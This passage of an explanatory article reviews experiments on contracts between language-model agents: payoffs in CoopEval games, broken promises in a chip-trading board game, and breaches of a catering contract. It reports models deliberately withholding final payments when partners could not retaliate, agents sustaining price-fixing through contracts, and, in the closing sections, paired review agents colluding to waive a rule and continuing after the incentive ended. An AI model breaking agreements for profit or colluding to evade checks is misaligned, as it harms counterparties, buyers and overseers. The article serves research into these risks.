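In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen's drafts made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but did not make cooperation weakly dominant. Only a difference of exactly 1 does this, because it leaves an agent indifferent whatever its partner does. Qwen apparently offset the temptation to defect but added no further incentive to cooperate.

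Contracts for the Traveler's Dilemma need more careful design because naming the highest number, 5, has to beat three alternatives. To make 5 weakly dominant, a contract must pay at least 2 more for naming 5 than for naming 4, and at least 3 more than for naming 2 or 3. Claude's contracts usually made naming 5 an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

In every game except the Trust Game, at least one draft got every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and the agents signed the winning drafts at an even higher rate.

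The gains were unequal. Across the four games, Gemini scored 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.2, 0.78 for Qwen, 0.56 for Claude and 0.45 for GPT-4o. A score above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated.

This can happen when a partner makes a mistake under a contract with large payments. If the difference in payment is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector whose partner cooperates gets 0 instead of 3. The cooperator gets 3 instead of 0, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. GPT-4o was prone to such mistakes. It sometimes identified one action as dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

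Claude's low score came largely from the Public Goods game, where it averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared once selection had reduced the share of occasional defectors.

Weaker models also had trouble with contracts in Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as a check and where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 5. Under contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged 3.53, about the same as with no mechanism, while repetition raised their averages to 4.38 and 4.94, respectively. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Since mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, the agents mainly need confidence that the others will cooperate, and negotiating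 payments may distract from that.

### Why refusing to sign remains an equilibrium

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues prove that their contract mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, but it also has one in which everyone refuses to sign and defects. Under the single-proposer theorem's procedure, agents can get stuck in mutual refusal only if two or more agents besides the proposer respond at once. In CoopEval, this can happen with just two agents, because the agent whose draft wins must also sign, at the same time as the other.

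Voting does not remove this equilibrium. If everyone intends to refuse whichever draft wins, no agent gains by drafting a better contract or by approving one. The models rarely refused in practice, but the experiments did not test whether agents that had seen others refuse would start refusing too.

### When agents can break their promises

In CoopEval, as in the earlier experiments with contracts, the program that runs the game makes the payments itself, so an agent can defect but cannot avoid paying the penalty. Two experiments from 2026 relax the assumption that payment is guaranteed.

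In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model crossed a small board of red and blue squares. Entering a square required a chip of its colour, and each player started with plenty of one colour and none of the other. The players could promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average across six models, the players failed to keep 32 per cent of their promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

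The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, a program made the agreed payments automatically, and a player that had too few chips to pay scored zero for the whole game. Total reward rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. In another, a language model acting as judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

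On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with the program and 46 per cent with the judge. The contracts in both versions covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. But with the judge, players proposed fewer than half as many further trades as with the program, and often said the contract already met their needs. The agreement in ordinary language seems to have made them too confident that they could finish without more trades.

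Where only one player needed help, the contracts enforced by the program raised the weaker player's reward by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is the opposite of the result in the single-proposer theorem, where a proposer who can make a final offer takes the whole gain. The stronger player could bargain for more, but the models often settled on equal numbers of squares.

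In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed enforcement. A customer and a caterer agree on prices, deliveries and payments over eleven weeks, and either can then break the agreement. To study breach separately from negotiation, they gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol ready-made contracts. Each model's partner was a program that complied until it detected a breach and then stopped dealing.

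The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke it most often, when playing the customer. It typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, when its partner could no longer retaliate. This earned it 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract in the same role.

The models broke easier contracts, in which a compliant caterer would have succeeded 95 per cent of the time, about as often as harder ones, in which it would have succeeded 55 per cent of the time. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and 56 per cent of the caterers' breaches as deliberate.

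Instructing the models not to break the contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, cut breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent of games. These prompts also reduced the models' earnings, and caterers given both earned much less than the program that complied. A user who wants higher profits can leave the prompts out, so they are a weak substitute for enforcement. If a third party held the final payment from the start and released it on delivery, the customer could not withhold it.

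None of these experiments updated the models' weights. Sajja and colleagues say it remains unclear how to train language models to keep their contracts. Training on profit alone could well make profitable breaches more common.

### What enforcement would require

Enforcement does not have to be perfect, but it has to be reliable enough for the size of the penalty. Suppose that in the running example an enforcer fines a defector with probability e and mistakenly fines a cooperator with probability w. With a fine of f, cooperating earns an agent

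f(e − w) − 1

more than defecting. If the enforcer makes no false accusations, a fine of 1.5 works only if it catches more than two thirds of defections. If it catches 60 per cent, the learners drift back towards defection even though the contract is still formally in force. A fine of 3 would keep them cooperating at that rate, and would still do so if the enforcer also fined one cooperator in ten by mistake.

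Larger fines also give agents more to gain from false accusations, because the accuser receives the fine. But a fine must be large enough to make complaining worthwhile for a wronged agent. If a complaint costs 2 and the fine is 1.5, no agent will complain, so the fine won't deter violations.

Before anyone can collect a fine, they have to know who owes it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. Agents are not legal entities, but this link can provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a person or company that a court can hold to it. The identity could stay private, with a trusted intermediary revealing it only when legal action required it. Banks already verify their customers, but Chan and colleagues found no comparable system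 for agents that deal directly with one another.

A lasting identity also matters for reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. In the running example, e is zero for an agent that can do this after every defection, however large the fine.

The parties also need a record of what happened. A simulation has access to every action, but the customer in the experiment by Sajja and colleagues sees only payments and deliveries. Only the caterer knows whether ingredients spoiled or failed to arrive, so a record of deliveries can prove that food was missing but not whether the caterer cheated or was unlucky. A contract can specify what should happen in either case, but the models negotiating in that experiment did not include such clauses unless prompted.

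Smart contracts, which are programs that make payments when set conditions hold, can transfer the money owed without relying on the payer's goodwill. They still depend on accurate information about whether the conditions hold, and on the payer having enough money. *Risks and Controls* suggests that agents could use cryptography to prove that they have sufficient funds without revealing their balance. In their simulation, Wyse and colleagues could set a player's score to zero if it failed to pay. Outside a simulation, an agent with no assets and no identifiable owner has little to lose by not paying.

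Contracts between agents also need someone to settle disputes. For valuable agreements, *Risks and Controls* recommends agreeing in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and a cancellation period, but notes that this process works only at human speed. Agents can make many more agreements while an arbitrator considers one. The framework therefore also recommends human approval before an agent makes a large or irreversible commitment.

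Chan and colleagues also propose "rollbacks", which void or undo an agent's actions. Rollbacks could be useful even if few organisations adopt them, unlike agent IDs, which are useful only if others recognise them. The law offers limited support so far. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

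### Contracts against outsiders

Better enforcement also helps agents keep agreements that harm other people. Suppose the two agents in the running example are sellers, and cooperating means charging a high price. A fine for cutting prices raises their combined reward from 2 to 6. If the high prices cost buyers 5, the total for sellers and buyers falls by 1. The contract still passes the equilibrium test and the continued-learning test, because both cover only the agents that signed it.

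In the story behind CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers choose prices, and they cooperate by both choosing the highest. The models saw only numbered actions, so they were not knowingly fixing prices. Contracts raised their average payoff from 2.19 to 4.13, and after selection it reached the maximum of 5. If the sellers had real customers, this result would count as successful collusion. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion that lowers overall welfare.

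Language-model agents may not need a contract to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they can collude when incentives or communication channels allow it. But a contract could stabilise collusion that would otherwise break down when one member cheated. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, whereas a smart contract carries out whatever terms it contains. Identifying the agents and keeping records could at least help a regulator trace the agreement to the companies that benefited.

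Cancelling a harmful agreement may not end the behaviour. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work and start colluding to waive a rule. They kept waiving it after the researchers removed the incentive that had produced the collusion. When a new agent replaced one of the pair, the remaining agent still waived the rule. If the incentive was still in place, the new pair also began to collude, and for two of the three models they did so faster than two new agents did.

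The paper finds that the agents' memory of their interaction sustains the collusion, and that part of that memory is often enough. However, the experiment's rule was impossible to satisfy, which may have given the agents a reason to keep waiving it after the reward was gone. The experiment also used no contract. Memory might also sustain beneficial cooperation after a contract ends, but Tewolde, Wyse, Sajja and their colleagues did not test what agents do after an enforced contract ends.
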